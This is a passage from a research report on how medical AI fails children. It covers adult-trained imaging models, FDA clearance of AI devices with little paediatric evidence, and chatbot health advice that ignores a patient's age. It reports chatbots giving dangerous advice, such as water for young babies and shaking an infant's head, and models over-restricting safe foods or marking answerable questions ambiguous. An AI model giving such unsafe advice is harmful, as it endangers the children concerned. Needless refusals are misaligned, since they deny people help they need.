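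The hospital could still have X-rayed babies differently from older children. Staff often use less radiation on small patients, which can reduce the contrast of the image. Erdman and colleagues tested this by adjusting the children's images to match the contrast of the adult ones, and the high false alarm rates in younger children remained. AuntMinnie reports the same result for the published version. The adjustment does not correct for babies moving more and being harder to position. Still, the errors are what one would expect from the known anatomy, and Shin and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors among the youngest children in South Korea. Age is therefore very likely a real cause, though the 50% error rate may partly reflect local conditions.

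### Adult models that worked on children

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that tested unmodified adult-trained models on children. All but two studies reported worse performance, and the models consistently performed worst on children aged two or under.

One of the exceptions was AI-Thyroid, a program that assesses thyroid lumps on ultrasound. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 in two groups of young patients, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in earlier studies of adults. The young patients were 15.5 years old on average, so their anatomy was already close to an adult's. The other exception was a program that outlines organs on CT scans of the head and neck. Researchers found no significant difference in its performance between adults and children, but the study included only 26 children, so a modest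 drop could have gone undetected.

The body part alone doesn't predict whether a model will transfer. Another thyroid program detected cancerous lumps as often in young patients as in adults, but it wrongly flagged 64% of harmless lumps in young patients, compared with 48% in adults.

Adult defaults can also make a program miss disease in children. Laborie and colleagues describe a test of two programs that look for small growths in the lungs on CT scans. The program that did better on adults found 95.5% of their growths but only 53.1% of children's. The other found 83.9% of adults' growths and 68.4% of children's, so a hospital that chose by adult results would have picked the worse program for children. The researchers attributed the lower detection rates in children to size, since the children's growths averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' averaged 11 mm.

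Researchers disagree about how accurate an adult-trained model must be to be useful for children. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, tested a pneumonia model whose AUROC fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children aged one to five. They consider this useful where data on children are scarce. Laborie and colleagues cite scores of 0.91 to 0.99 for models trained on children from what appears to be the same Chinese dataset. Training and testing on images from one hospital probably inflates those scores, but the difference is large enough that the adult model is a stopgap at best.

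### Retraining on children's images

Training on children's images usually recovers most of the lost performance, and sometimes a few dozen patients are enough. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* trained a model to outline hepatoblastoma, a liver tumour that mainly affects young children. The model was trained on CT scans from 56 patients and tested on 48 others. Its Dice coefficient, which is 0 when two outlines don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly, was 0.86 against the experts' consensus, compared with 0.55 for an adult-trained model.

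Most of the retraining studies that Laborie and colleagues reviewed also involve outlining organs, so they are only indirect evidence about enlarged hearts. In one, by Kumar and colleagues, an adult-trained model scored between 0.07 and 0.65 on children aged 0 to 2, depending on the organ. A model trained on both adults and children scored 0.79 to 0.97 across all organs and ages of children, and did as well on adults as the adult-trained model.

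Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Chatterjee and colleagues found that fine-tuning an adult model on children's CT scans worked about as well as training a new one on children alone. But fine-tuning can make the model worse for its original patients. When Bermudez and colleagues fine-tuned a brain-scan model only on children, its Dice score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on children and fell from 0.715 to 0.698 on adults. Including adult scans in the new training reduced the drop in the adult score to about 0.01 and made the children's gain only 0.01 smaller.

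Babies have the most to gain from models adapted to children. Candemir and colleagues added models of children's lung shapes to a program that traces the edges of the lungs. Its Dice score rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for children under two, but only from 0.938 to 0.945 for those aged 11 to 17. Adding mostly teenagers to a dataset would therefore raise the share of children without helping the patients for whom the models work worst.

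### Changing the cut-off

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial program, but they may be able to change the score at which it raises an alarm. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with the Lunit program on 958 children aged 2 to 14, of whom 200 had a relevant disease. Raising the cut-off from the adult value of 15 to 44.5 increased specificity from 82.3% to 92.4% and reduced sensitivity from 87.5% to 80%. This meant about 76 fewer false alarms and 15 more missed cases. The change may not be worthwhile if a missed case is much more harmful than a false alarm. The researchers chose the new cut-off using the same children they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse elsewhere.

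The right adjustment depends on the disease. Laborie and colleagues report that, in a later study, Shin and colleagues lowered the cut-off for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest, to catch more cases. In children aged two or under, sensitivity rose only from 50% to 60%. Moving a cut-off changes how many images the program flags, but not how it ranks them. If the program scores many healthy babies above a sick one, any cut-off low enough to catch the sick baby will also flag those healthy babies.

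A cut-off for each age group might reduce the false alarms for enlarged hearts, because healthy babies as a group seem to score high. To set one for babies, developers would need the patients' ages and X-rays of babies with and without the condition. Agarwal and colleagues left out children under two because their anatomy and diseases differ so much from those of older children.

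## AI medical devices cleared without evidence in children

By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, about 78% of them for radiology (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). No American rule automatically requires a company to test such a device on children or to state whether it did. Most of the labels don't mention age, so a radiologist who runs one of these programs on a child's scan often can't tell whether it was designed for children.

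### How the FDA clears an AI device

The riskiest medical devices need premarket approval, for which the company submits its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of lower-risk device can go through a route called De Novo, which also requires such evidence. Nearly all AI devices take a third route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness.

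*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 submissions for AI devices. Of these, 925 (97.2%) went through 510(k), 23 through De Novo and 4 through premarket approval. The FDA's median review time was 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval.

Suppose a company tests the first program for spotting collapsed lungs on adults' X-rays, and its label doesn't mention age. A second company shows that its program is as accurate as the first on another set of adult X-rays, and a third company shows that its program matches the second. Each comparison may be sound, but no company has tested its program on infants. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that the 510(k) pathway lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next in this way. Later devices inherit the first device's reference population,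 even if their makers never chose it.

The FDA expects companies to validate their algorithms by testing the finished product on patients' data. But it doesn't require them to say whether the test included children or to put the intended ages on the label, as Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) point out in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Zapotoczny and colleagues trace the gap in labels to the regulations. The rules for drug labels cover use in children, but the rules for device labels contain no instructions about age.

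An AI device classed as "pediatric" may not be meant for children, because the FDA's device centre applies the word to anyone under 22, while its drug centre stops at 16. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 AI devices with labels that covered some patients under 22, but 74 of those labels covered only patients 18 and older.

### Two counts of devices for children

Brewster and colleagues took every AI device on the FDA's public list from November 1995 to March 2024 and dropped six with missing documents, which left 876. Two researchers independently read the approval documents for each device, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers only counted a device as authorised for children if its documents explicitly mentioned patients under 18. They found 149 such devices (17.0%). Another 292 were explicitly for adults only, and the documents for the remaining 435 did not mention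 children.

Of the 149 devices for children, 28 (18.8%) had documents that reported children in the test data, and 22 (14.8%) had documents that reported only adults. For the other 99 (66.4%), the documents did not show whether the test data included children.

The 18.8% counts only devices with a reported test in children, so the share that companies tested on children could be higher. If the tests of all 99 unclear devices had included children, the share would be 85%. Among the 50 devices with a clear answer, it was 56%, though companies that disclose ages may not be typical. The firmest finding is that the FDA authorised 22 devices for use in children even though their reported tests included only adults. A summary by Boston Children's Hospital, *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children*, describes the 18.8% as devices with children's data built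 into their algorithms, but the study measured testing, not training.

Zapotoczny and colleagues used the FDA's list as it stood in November 2024. A language model extracted the "indications for use", the short statement of what a device is for, from each document, and people checked the output. The team then sorted the statements by their wording about age. Of these, 565 did not mention age, 272 were for adults, 102 were for all ages and 42 specifically covered ages between 0 and 17. Those 42 are the 4.4% in the study's headline result. Thirty-five of them also covered adults, and the other seven submissions were for five products made only for children. The FDA authorised the first of these five in 2020, 25 years after it authorised the first AI device.

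The percentages from the two studies differ mainly because they answer different questions.

| Share | Count | Denominator | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 42 of 952 | All AI submissions | Label covers specific ages under 18 |
| 10.7% | 102 of 952 | All AI submissions | Label covers all ages in general terms |
| 17.0% | 149 of 876 | All AI devices with documents | Documents explicitly allow use under 18 |
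| 18.8% | 28 of 149 | Devices authorised for children | Documents report children in the test data |
| 3.2% | 28 of 876 | All AI devices with documents | Device is for children and documents report children in the test data |

Adding the specific and all-ages labels in the later study gives 144 devices, or 15.1%, close to the earlier study's 149. The later study covered a longer list, so its count should have been slightly higher. It used only the indications statement, while Brewster and colleagues read the approval documents more widely, which may explain the difference. Laborie and colleagues cite a narrower count of radiology devices, in which only 4 of 213 (2%) were clearly labeled for use in children.

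The 102 all-ages labels are the hardest to interpret. Most are for radiology devices, and some may be for equipment for which age matters little. But none of the submissions listed a registered clinical trial, so outsiders can't use trial records to check whether children took part in testing. The FDA reviewed these submissions in a median of 107 days, compared with 162 days for devices labeled with specific children's ages. The two groups contain different kinds of device, so the label wording may not have caused the difference. A company can apparently label a device for use in children without naming an age or publishing a result for them.

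### Adult tools in hospitals that treat children

American doctors may use both drugs and devices off-label. A doctor who prescribes an adult drug to a child usually knows the patient's age and has to choose a dose. But a hospital might connect imaging software to its X-ray system once and send it every image, including children's. Off-label use can then become routine without anyone deciding to use the software for a particular child.

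Triage software, which moves urgent-looking scans up a radiologist's queue, can disadvantage children in two ways. A program trained on adults may miss a serious finding in a child's scan and leave the scan at the back of the queue. Laborie and colleagues report that American radiologists issued a public warning about this in 2022. If the program is switched off for children, adult scans can still be moved ahead of theirs. For example, if a radiologist reads ten scans an hour, a child whose scan is sixth in the queue would normally wait half an hour, but would wait an hour if the program moved five more adult scans ahead. Those adults may well be more urgent, but the program has not assessed the child's scan for comparison.

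The American College of Radiology (ACR) asks hospitals to consider the effect on children before they introduce an AI program designed only for adults, and to check afterwards whether children's results take longer. It also tells radiologists to ask vendors whether a program has been tested in children and whether the FDA has cleared it for them. A white paper from its pediatric working group, summarised by ACR (2023), recommends testing adult programs on groups of children before using them in children's care.

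A joint statement by several radiology societies, *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, suggests testing AI programs in a silent trial. The hospital runs the program on children's scans, hides the output from the treating doctors, and compares it with the radiologists' reports. A local committee decides what accuracy is good enough, because the acceptable error rate depends on the task. The statement also advises against using AI in investigations of suspected child abuse. A 2026 review led by the radiologist Amit Gupta, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*, recommends that radiologists keep reviewing all AI output for children. It cites an adult-trained program that detected as few as 19% of tuberculosis cases on children's chest X-rays.

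Silent trials take staff and time that a small hospital may not have. In advice offered through Boston Children's Hospital, Brewster and a co-author recommend consulting the device's documentation, which takes less work. By their count, however, the FDA documents for two thirds of the devices authorised for children would not show whether there is evidence in children.

### Whether disclosure would lead companies to exclude children

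The ACR wants every device label to state, in standard wording, the ages of the people it was tested on, the ages it is suitable for, and a warning if the FDA hasn't cleared it for children. Zapotoczny and colleagues want the FDA to record ages in structured, searchable data fields. They also want any company that claims its device works for all ages to report its results in children, or at least justify leaving them out. The radiology societies' statement also proposes a safety rating for use in children, inspired partly by the age ratings on films and video games.

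In Policywise's *Beyond the label*, R. Brandon Hunter, Kolaleh Eskandanian and Chester Koh support disclosure but warn that it could backfire. Testing in children costs money, and the market is small. A company that has to declare whether its device is for children may therefore just print "not indicated for pediatric use", turning "passive omission" into "active exclusion". They call for financial incentives and want the FDA to accept smaller samples and evidence from routine care. All three help lead an FDA-supported consortium that assists developers of children's devices, so they know these costs well but also have an interest in more support.

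The history of drug labels supports their prediction, since drug companies lost few sales by printing the disclaimer about children. Disclosure could work if the disclaimer put enough sales at risk. Suppose a company earns $1 million from hospitals that use its program on children, and a proper test would cost $300,000. The company gains by testing only if the disclaimer would drive away more than 30% of that business. It therefore has a reason to test if hospitals refuse to run untested programs on children, but will print the disclaimer if they ignore labels. The effect of a disclosure rule would depend heavily on whether hospitals follow the ACR's advice about questioning sellers.

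Exclusion also does less harm than the warning implies. When a label rules out children instead of leaving them unmentioned, a radiologist has a reason to run a silent trial or do without the program. Companies already exclude children openly on more than a quarter of AI devices. A rule can also require companies to disclose facts about the test, such as the patients' ages, as well as the intended use. A company could still avoid promising that its program works in children, but it couldn't hide that everyone in its test data was over 40.

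Hunter and colleagues also suggest that the FDA penalises children's devices with slower reviews, citing a median review time of 162 days, against 134 for other devices. This evidence is weak because the difference only just reached statistical significance (P = .049) and the comparison didn't adjust for the type of device. Neurology devices, which generally took longer to review than radiology devices, made up 31% of the children's group but under 4% of the whole list. Better evidence of a higher standard for children's devices is that 14.3% of their submissions listed a registered trial, against 2.2% of the rest, though that 14.3% is only six submissions.

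### What carries over from the drug laws

The six extra months of exclusivity for drugs work because the FDA can hold back generic copies. A device cleared through 510(k) has no exclusivity period to extend, since competitors can name it as a predicate as soon as it is on the market. Congress could bar them from naming it for six months, but they could often use another predicate. A reward for AI devices would have to be something else, such as a grant, a tax credit or a faster review.

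Grants would probably suit this industry better than a bonus tied to sales. Of the 372 companies that Zapotoczny and colleagues counted, 228 had only one AI device on the market, while the six largest held nearly a quarter of all the devices. A reward that grew with sales would go mostly to large manufacturers. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that AI start-ups raise money in short cycles and that investors value clearance more than evidence of benefit, so a payment years later might not persuade start-ups to test in children. The ACR favours extra research funding, or more resources at the FDA for clearing children's devices.

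Hunter and colleagues suggest borrowing from the programmes for orphan drugs and humanitarian use devices. The device programme lets a company sell a device for a rare condition after showing that its probable benefit outweighs the risk, without fully proving that it works. But the condition must affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year, so software that reads ordinary chest X-rays would not qualify. If the standard of proof were relaxed for common uses, more labels would include children's ages, but with less evidence to support each one.

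A mandate to study children would be easier to justify for imaging software than for drugs, because a company can test the software on scans that hospitals have already taken, without recruiting children or exposing them to extra radiation or an untried drug. Yet most of the policy proposals stop short of a general mandate. Zapotoczny and colleagues come closest, with their reporting requirement for all-ages devices. Marla Sammer and co-authors had earlier called for action by Congress as well as the FDA, in a viewpoint reported in Health Imaging's *Radiologists want ‘immediate’ action to ensure AI is safe*. At the time, the FDA had approved only one of more than 100 imaging algorithms for children.

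Stored scans still have to include enough sick children. If a program detects a share p of cases and a researcher wants to know that share to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of children with the disease must be about

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

If a program detects 90% of cases, a study needs 139 cases to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. In the South Korean hospital study of the Lunit program, only 20 of 2,273 children's X-rays showed an enlarged heart. At that rate, a researcher would need nearly 16,000 X-rays to find 139 cases. Separate estimates for newborns, infants, older children and teenagers would need 139 cases in each group.

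Few hospitals could collect that many alone, which is the main argument for shared datasets. Zapotoczny and colleagues want federal agencies and groups of hospitals to pay for these datasets, and the radiology societies want national and international organisations to oversee open registries for rare diseases. Gupta and colleagues also recommend federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without sharing their scans. Large collections are possible, and Zapotoczny and colleagues describe a research project, NeoCLIP, that assembled over 20,000 newborns' chest X-rays from 16 years of records. But qualified people must label the images, and Agarwal and colleagues list a shortage of children's radiologists among the obstacles.

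Researchers can use stored scans to test whether a program reads images correctly, but not whether children recover better when doctors use it. Evidence about recovery is scarce even for adults. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. Almost all the trials excluded children.

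Software also changes after clearance, unlike a drug's active ingredient. A test in children applies to the version tested, and an update that improves accuracy in adults could reduce it in infants. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final FDA guidance whose current version dates from August 2025, covers such updates. In this kind of plan, a company describes in advance what it will change and how it will assess each change, according to the law firm Knobbe. Once a set of children's scans exists, the company could test every new version on it at little cost.

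Zapotoczny and colleagues propose using these plans to add children later. A company would start with little data on children, commit to collecting more after launch, and extend the label as the evidence improved. This resembles the deferrals in the drug mandate, under which most studies ran late. Limiting the label to adults until the new data arrived would at least give the company a commercial reason to finish collecting the data.

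### American and European rules in late 2026

American law already has two weaker provisions on children and devices, both from 2007. A company that applies for premarket approval must describe the groups of children who have the condition the device is meant to treat or diagnose, if that information is readily available. This requirement doesn't cover 510(k) submissions, so it excludes nearly all AI devices. The FDA can also order a company to monitor a moderate- or high-risk device after it goes on sale if the agency expects significant use in children. Such an order could cover imaging software, but the FDA isn't required to issue one.

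FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the agency's main guidance on what AI submissions should contain, is still a draft marked "not for implementation", and even final guidance of this kind isn't legally binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing the draft and drafting guidance on generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

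European device law is formally stricter than US law because it requires a device's instructions to specify which patients the device is for. Even so, *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* finds that, in both Europe and the United States, it is unclear whether AI tools are meant for children.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether a system, given its intended purpose, is likely to harm people under 18. Article 10 requires the data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended to be used on, and suited to them. Neither article specifically requires a study in children or published results for each age group. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. Under the original text they would start in August 2027, but in November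 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

Both articles depend on the purpose the company declares. A company that labels its program for adults could argue that children fall outside that purpose, even if hospitals use it on them. But Article 9 also requires companies to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and regulators could decide that routine use on children's scans counts as such misuse.

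## Chatbot health advice that does not ask the patient's age

A parent who asks a chatbot about a sick child may act on the advice straight away, with nobody to catch a mistake as a radiologist can when imaging software misreads a child's scan. A chatbot will usually answer a one-line question that gives neither age nor weight, while hospital software can block an order until someone enters a weight. Draelos and colleagues, who reported the unsafe advice about mucus in a child's throat, measured how often such answers go wrong.

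### The HealthAdvice study

The researchers' dataset, HealthAdvice, contains 222 questions that search engines suggest to users, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Seventy-three concern children, 37 of them about newborns and infants and 36 about older children. The rest cover internal medicine and women's health. In late 2024 the researchers typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of four chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. This gave them 888 answers.

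Fifteen physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write. The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude, 27.5% for Gemini, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. The share of answers that could harm a patient who followed them ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

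The most common fault was that chatbots did not take a history, meaning they did not ask the patient the questions a doctor would need answered first. Almost none of the answers included such questions, so physicians recorded the fault only when it made the answer problematic. A chatbot could therefore ask nothing and avoid the fault by luck or by covering the possibilities.

Llama gave false, outdated or otherwise problematic information more than three times as often as Claude, but the four chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they failed to take a history. A study of this size could miss modest differences, but one plausible explanation for the similarity is that all four companies had trained their chatbots to answer immediately.

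Only one physician rated each answer, so an unusually strict or lenient rater could have shifted the percentages. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable, because the same physician rated all four answers to a question. The researchers did not analyse the results by topic, so the study gives no separate error rate for children. It also gives no error rate for doctors answering the same questions in writing.

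Search suggestions may also differ from what people type into a chatbot, where they can add details as they go. Researchers have since begun to study real conversations, and Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026) describes a collection of 11,000 across 21 medical specialties. The questions did not resemble exam questions at all, and some answers were technically correct but unsafe because they missed medical context.

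### Water for infants

Several of the chatbots recommended water for infants in answer to various questions. Plain water can dilute the salts in a young baby's blood enough to kill, and Draelos and colleagues say babies under six months should not be given any. They reject the defence that every parent knows this, because infants have died after caregivers gave them water.

When asked what to do about a constipated child, GPT-4o addressed the parent of a "baby" and suggested water or diluted fruit juice, which is dangerous advice for the youngest babies. The model had narrowed the age without being asked to, so its default here was not simply an older child. If the default was a baby of eight or nine months, the reference population was older infants, as it partly was with chloramphenicol. In that case, a chatbot would need to ask for the age in months, because asking only "Is this a baby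 or an older child?" would repeat the mistake.

Another question was how to get playdough out of a child's ear, and GPT-4o suggested gently shaking the child's head. The physician pointed out that an older sibling might have put the playdough in an infant's ear, and that shaking an infant can cause brain damage. Few of these parents will be asking about a baby, but the possible harm is severe. The chatbot could avoid it by leaving out the shaking, without having to ask the child's age.

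All four chatbots failed on nine of the 222 questions. One was about a child's phlegmy cough, and another was about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is. The patient's age is therefore one of several facts the chatbots should have asked about.

### Dose calculations and exam questions

Chatbots did much better on tests that gave them the facts they needed. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025) tested three models and 101 nurses from children's and newborn departments on nine calculations of children's doses. The nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 66%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.0 got every answer right, although GPT-4o gave the most unsafe answers in HealthAdvice that same year.

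Nine questions are too few to establish that a model is reliable. A model that gets 90% of such calculations right would still have a 39% chance of answering all nine correctly (0.9⁹ = 0.39).

Exam questions provide a larger sample. *Are LLMs Ready for Pediatrics?* divided MedQA, a standard collection of medical exam questions, into 1,461 questions on adults and 1,653 on children. GPT-4o scored 83.6% on the adult questions and 83.2% on the children's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did about equally well on both. The other five models did significantly worse on the children's questions, some by more than 10 percentage points.

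These results suggest that much of GPT-4o's trouble in HealthAdvice was a selection failure. The model apparently had about as much knowledge of children's medicine as of adult medicine, at least for exam purposes, but it did not identify which patient it was advising. The comparison isn't controlled, because exam questions list possible answers, while the physicians in HealthAdvice judged free text against a specialist's standard. GPT-4o could also have scored 83% on the children's questions without having learned the rule about water.

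The study *Same Question, Different Answers* (October 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison because it asked six models, including GPT-5.5, the same question about giving up smoking on behalf of people in four age groups. The models mentioned prescription medicines much less often to teenagers than to adults, so they do adjust medical advice when they know the person's age.

The same study tested an instruction meant to ensure that everyone received the same basic facts. The instruction narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, but the models then mentioned prescription medicines in 75% to 100% of their answers to teenagers. Guidelines do not recommend these medicines for minors, so the instruction may have led the models to give teenagers advice meant for adults. The study proposes varying the basic facts by age instead.

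### Mistakes that remain when the age is known

Models make some errors even when they have all the details, because they lack knowledge or reason incorrectly. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) tested four chatbots on 60 written cases of children taking medicines. Half the cases contained one error in the dose, the frequency or the choice of drug. Every case gave complete and accurate information, so the chatbots did not need to ask for more details.

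GPT-4o classified 76.7% of the cases correctly in English, well below its perfect score on the nine calculations. GPT-5 scored 81.7%, catching 27 of the 30 errors but wrongly flagging 8 of the 30 correct prescriptions. Such false alarms could lead a parent to withhold a medicine that the child needs. The study warns against generalising from the earlier perfect score. Choosing a suitable drug requires more medical knowledge than multiplying a dose by a weight, which probably explains much of the difference.

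Chanci, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the capability of large language models*, tested eight freely downloadable models on 100 multiple-choice questions about children's intensive care. The best, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 78%, about the same as six doctors training in the specialty. The models did well on ethics but badly on calculations, which the researchers call a "prohibitive barrier" to use. All eight were modest in size, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models. The study also had no adult questions for comparison. A model that is bad at arithmetic will get adults' doses wrong too, so its errors would not show a default against children.

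Newborn medicine may be the weakest area. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* cites a test in which ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, answered only 46% of 936 questions about newborns correctly. It also tested 12 newer models on more than 200 real cases, first with the initial examination and then with test results or changes in the patient's condition. The highest average score for case reasoning was 0.58 out of 1, even though the leading models did well on exam questions. This result is probably more relevant to parents than an exam score, because a parent's conversation with a chatbot also develops in stages.

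### How current models handle missing information

The HealthAdvice models are two years old, and newer ones are better at detecting missing information. The most widely used test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026). One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines as detecting that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reported that the best models that year were still unreliable at it.

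OpenAI's later *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* includes "recognizing when more context is needed" in its definition of progress in health. Search Engine Journal reports that in a comparison of 3,500 responses, physicians found that older models failed to ask for more context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and so did other physicians writing their own replies.

Researchers often publish only a total HealthBench score. In November 2026, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gave length-adjusted scores of 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations. These totals do not show how either model handles missing details, including a missing age. Draelos and colleagues add that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician has listed that danger for the conversation. A reply that recommends water for a baby would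 therefore lose no points for it if no physician had listed that risk.

DoseBench, a benchmark of questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, directly measures whether models recognise missing information. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, and labelled each yes, no or ambiguous. Forty-two are ambiguous, for example because the person does not say when they took the last dose. The researchers also tried using a short checklist to instruct the models to consider the strength, the timing and any missing facts.

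| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | With the checklist | Overall accuracy | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5% | 33.3% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.0% | 95.2% | 62.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 78.6% | 95.2% | 54.8% | 42.6% |

The newer models detected far more of the ambiguous questions, even with extended reasoning switched off. The checklist raised detection further but also led the two newer models to label many answerable questions ambiguous. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell below the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering yes.

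DoseBench also has an adult default. It leaves out children's dosing, and its answer key assumes "an otherwise healthy adult" unless the question says otherwise. The paper states this assumption, but the standard prompt omits it and instructs models to choose "ambiguous" if they would otherwise have to make unsupported assumptions. A model that chose "ambiguous" because the patient might be a child would be following the prompt, but the key would often mark it wrong. Some of the newer models' apparent mistakes could be this kind of caution, although the published scores do not show how many.

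Other tests measure how much a model improves when it is given the missing fact. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) removed the patient's health condition from 487 questions about whether a food was safe. A separate program then asked a simulated patient for the condition and passed it to the model. Of the 186 foods that were unsafe for the patient, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 42 without the condition and 6 with it. GPT-5.5's wrong approvals fell from 22 to 14. Rewording the question without adding the condition raised wrong approvals to 70 for Claude and 65 for GPT-5.5.

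Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong approvals instead rose from 5 to 26 when it was given the patient's condition. It had been more cautious without that information, forbidding 15.3% of the safe foods rather than 7.0%. A model can therefore protect an unknown patient by refusing more foods, but this also restricts people who don't need the protection. GPT-5.5 was right 88% of the time before it was given any information about the patient, so the food alone must often have been enough to indicate the answer.

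Models also differ in when they choose to ask. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, showed three models parts of 50 synthetic medical cases and let them give a diagnosis, request one more fact or refer the case to a doctor. The models did not all make the same choice in 137 of 200 situations. Even after seeing the whole file, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half the cases. The facts it requested did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses than facts picked at random. A model that tends to ask therefore also has to pick the right question.

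Tests that focus on children have other gaps. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) scores models on a 15-point scale for avoiding firm diagnoses, referring patients to a doctor, hedging, recognising emergencies and not giving doses. A chatbot could get full marks without asking how old the child is. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) compares replies with and without an age, and finds that replies suit children much better when the model is given the age. But in this test the child asks the questions, and the scores measure how well the reply suits a child of 7 to 11, not whether it is medically right for a patient of a given age.

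None of these tests isolates how models handle medical questions that leave out the patient's age. A suitable test would remove only the child's age from parents' questions and score whether the model asks for it or gives separate advice for infants. The evidence that newer models notice missing facts in general is encouraging, but it does not show that they have stopped recommending water for young babies.

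### Answering at once with age bands

A chatbot can avoid the mistake without asking the patient's age by answering immediately and dividing its advice by age. For mucus, it could first say that a baby under six months should have only breast milk or formula, then suggest water and soup for older children. For a fever, it could first warn that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs emergency care.

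An answer divided into age bands gives the parent of a sick baby the warning in the first message, even if they never send a second. The parent also learns that age matters, so they can correct the chatbot or pass on the right advice to a grandparent. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the family doctors' organisation AAFP, argues that chatbots must get better at asking questions, because patients may not realise which information is relevant. Age bands address part of that concern by identifying age as relevant. They also fit the physicians' standard in HealthAdvice, which did not penalise a chatbot for asking nothing if its answer was sound.

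Advice split into age bands works best when it depends on one fact that the reader knows. It becomes unwieldy when it depends on several. If the right advice depends on three age bands and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child is drinking normally, a complete reply needs 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 branches, while a conversation needs four questions. A dose in milligrams per kilogram also requires the child's weight. A premature baby may be in an older band by date of birth than by development.

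The physicians in HealthAdvice could mark an answer down for putting a critical point at the end of a long reply, where a patient was unlikely to see it. Advice for the youngest babies should therefore come first, even though most readers will not need it.

Scoring rules can also push developers towards either asking the patient's age or giving advice for each age band. The length adjustment in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* subtracts 0.00784 points, on a 100-point scale, for each character above 2,000 on HealthBench Hard, and adds the same amount for each character below. Adding a 100-character line for each of three age bands would lower a long answer's score by about 2.4 points. A reply that only asks a 100-character question would gain about 15 points for brevity, though it would miss any criteria that call for advice. A single criterion about infants could easily outweigh the small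 penalty for including age bands.

Neither approach helps if the model's advice for infants is wrong. GPT-4o's constipation reply already addressed the parent of a baby, and a "for babies" heading above the same advice would only have made it look more carefully chosen. A model with the right answers can combine the two approaches by opening with the warning for the youngest babies, then asking the child's age before going into detail.

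## Questions that leave out the country

The emergency phone number is 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain, so a chatbot asked for the number in Spanish cannot tell which one the person needs. Researchers have tested models more thoroughly on questions that leave out the country than on questions that leave out the person's age. Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test called LocQA from 44 questions that don't name a country, on topics such as the drinking age, the national currency and the start of the school year.

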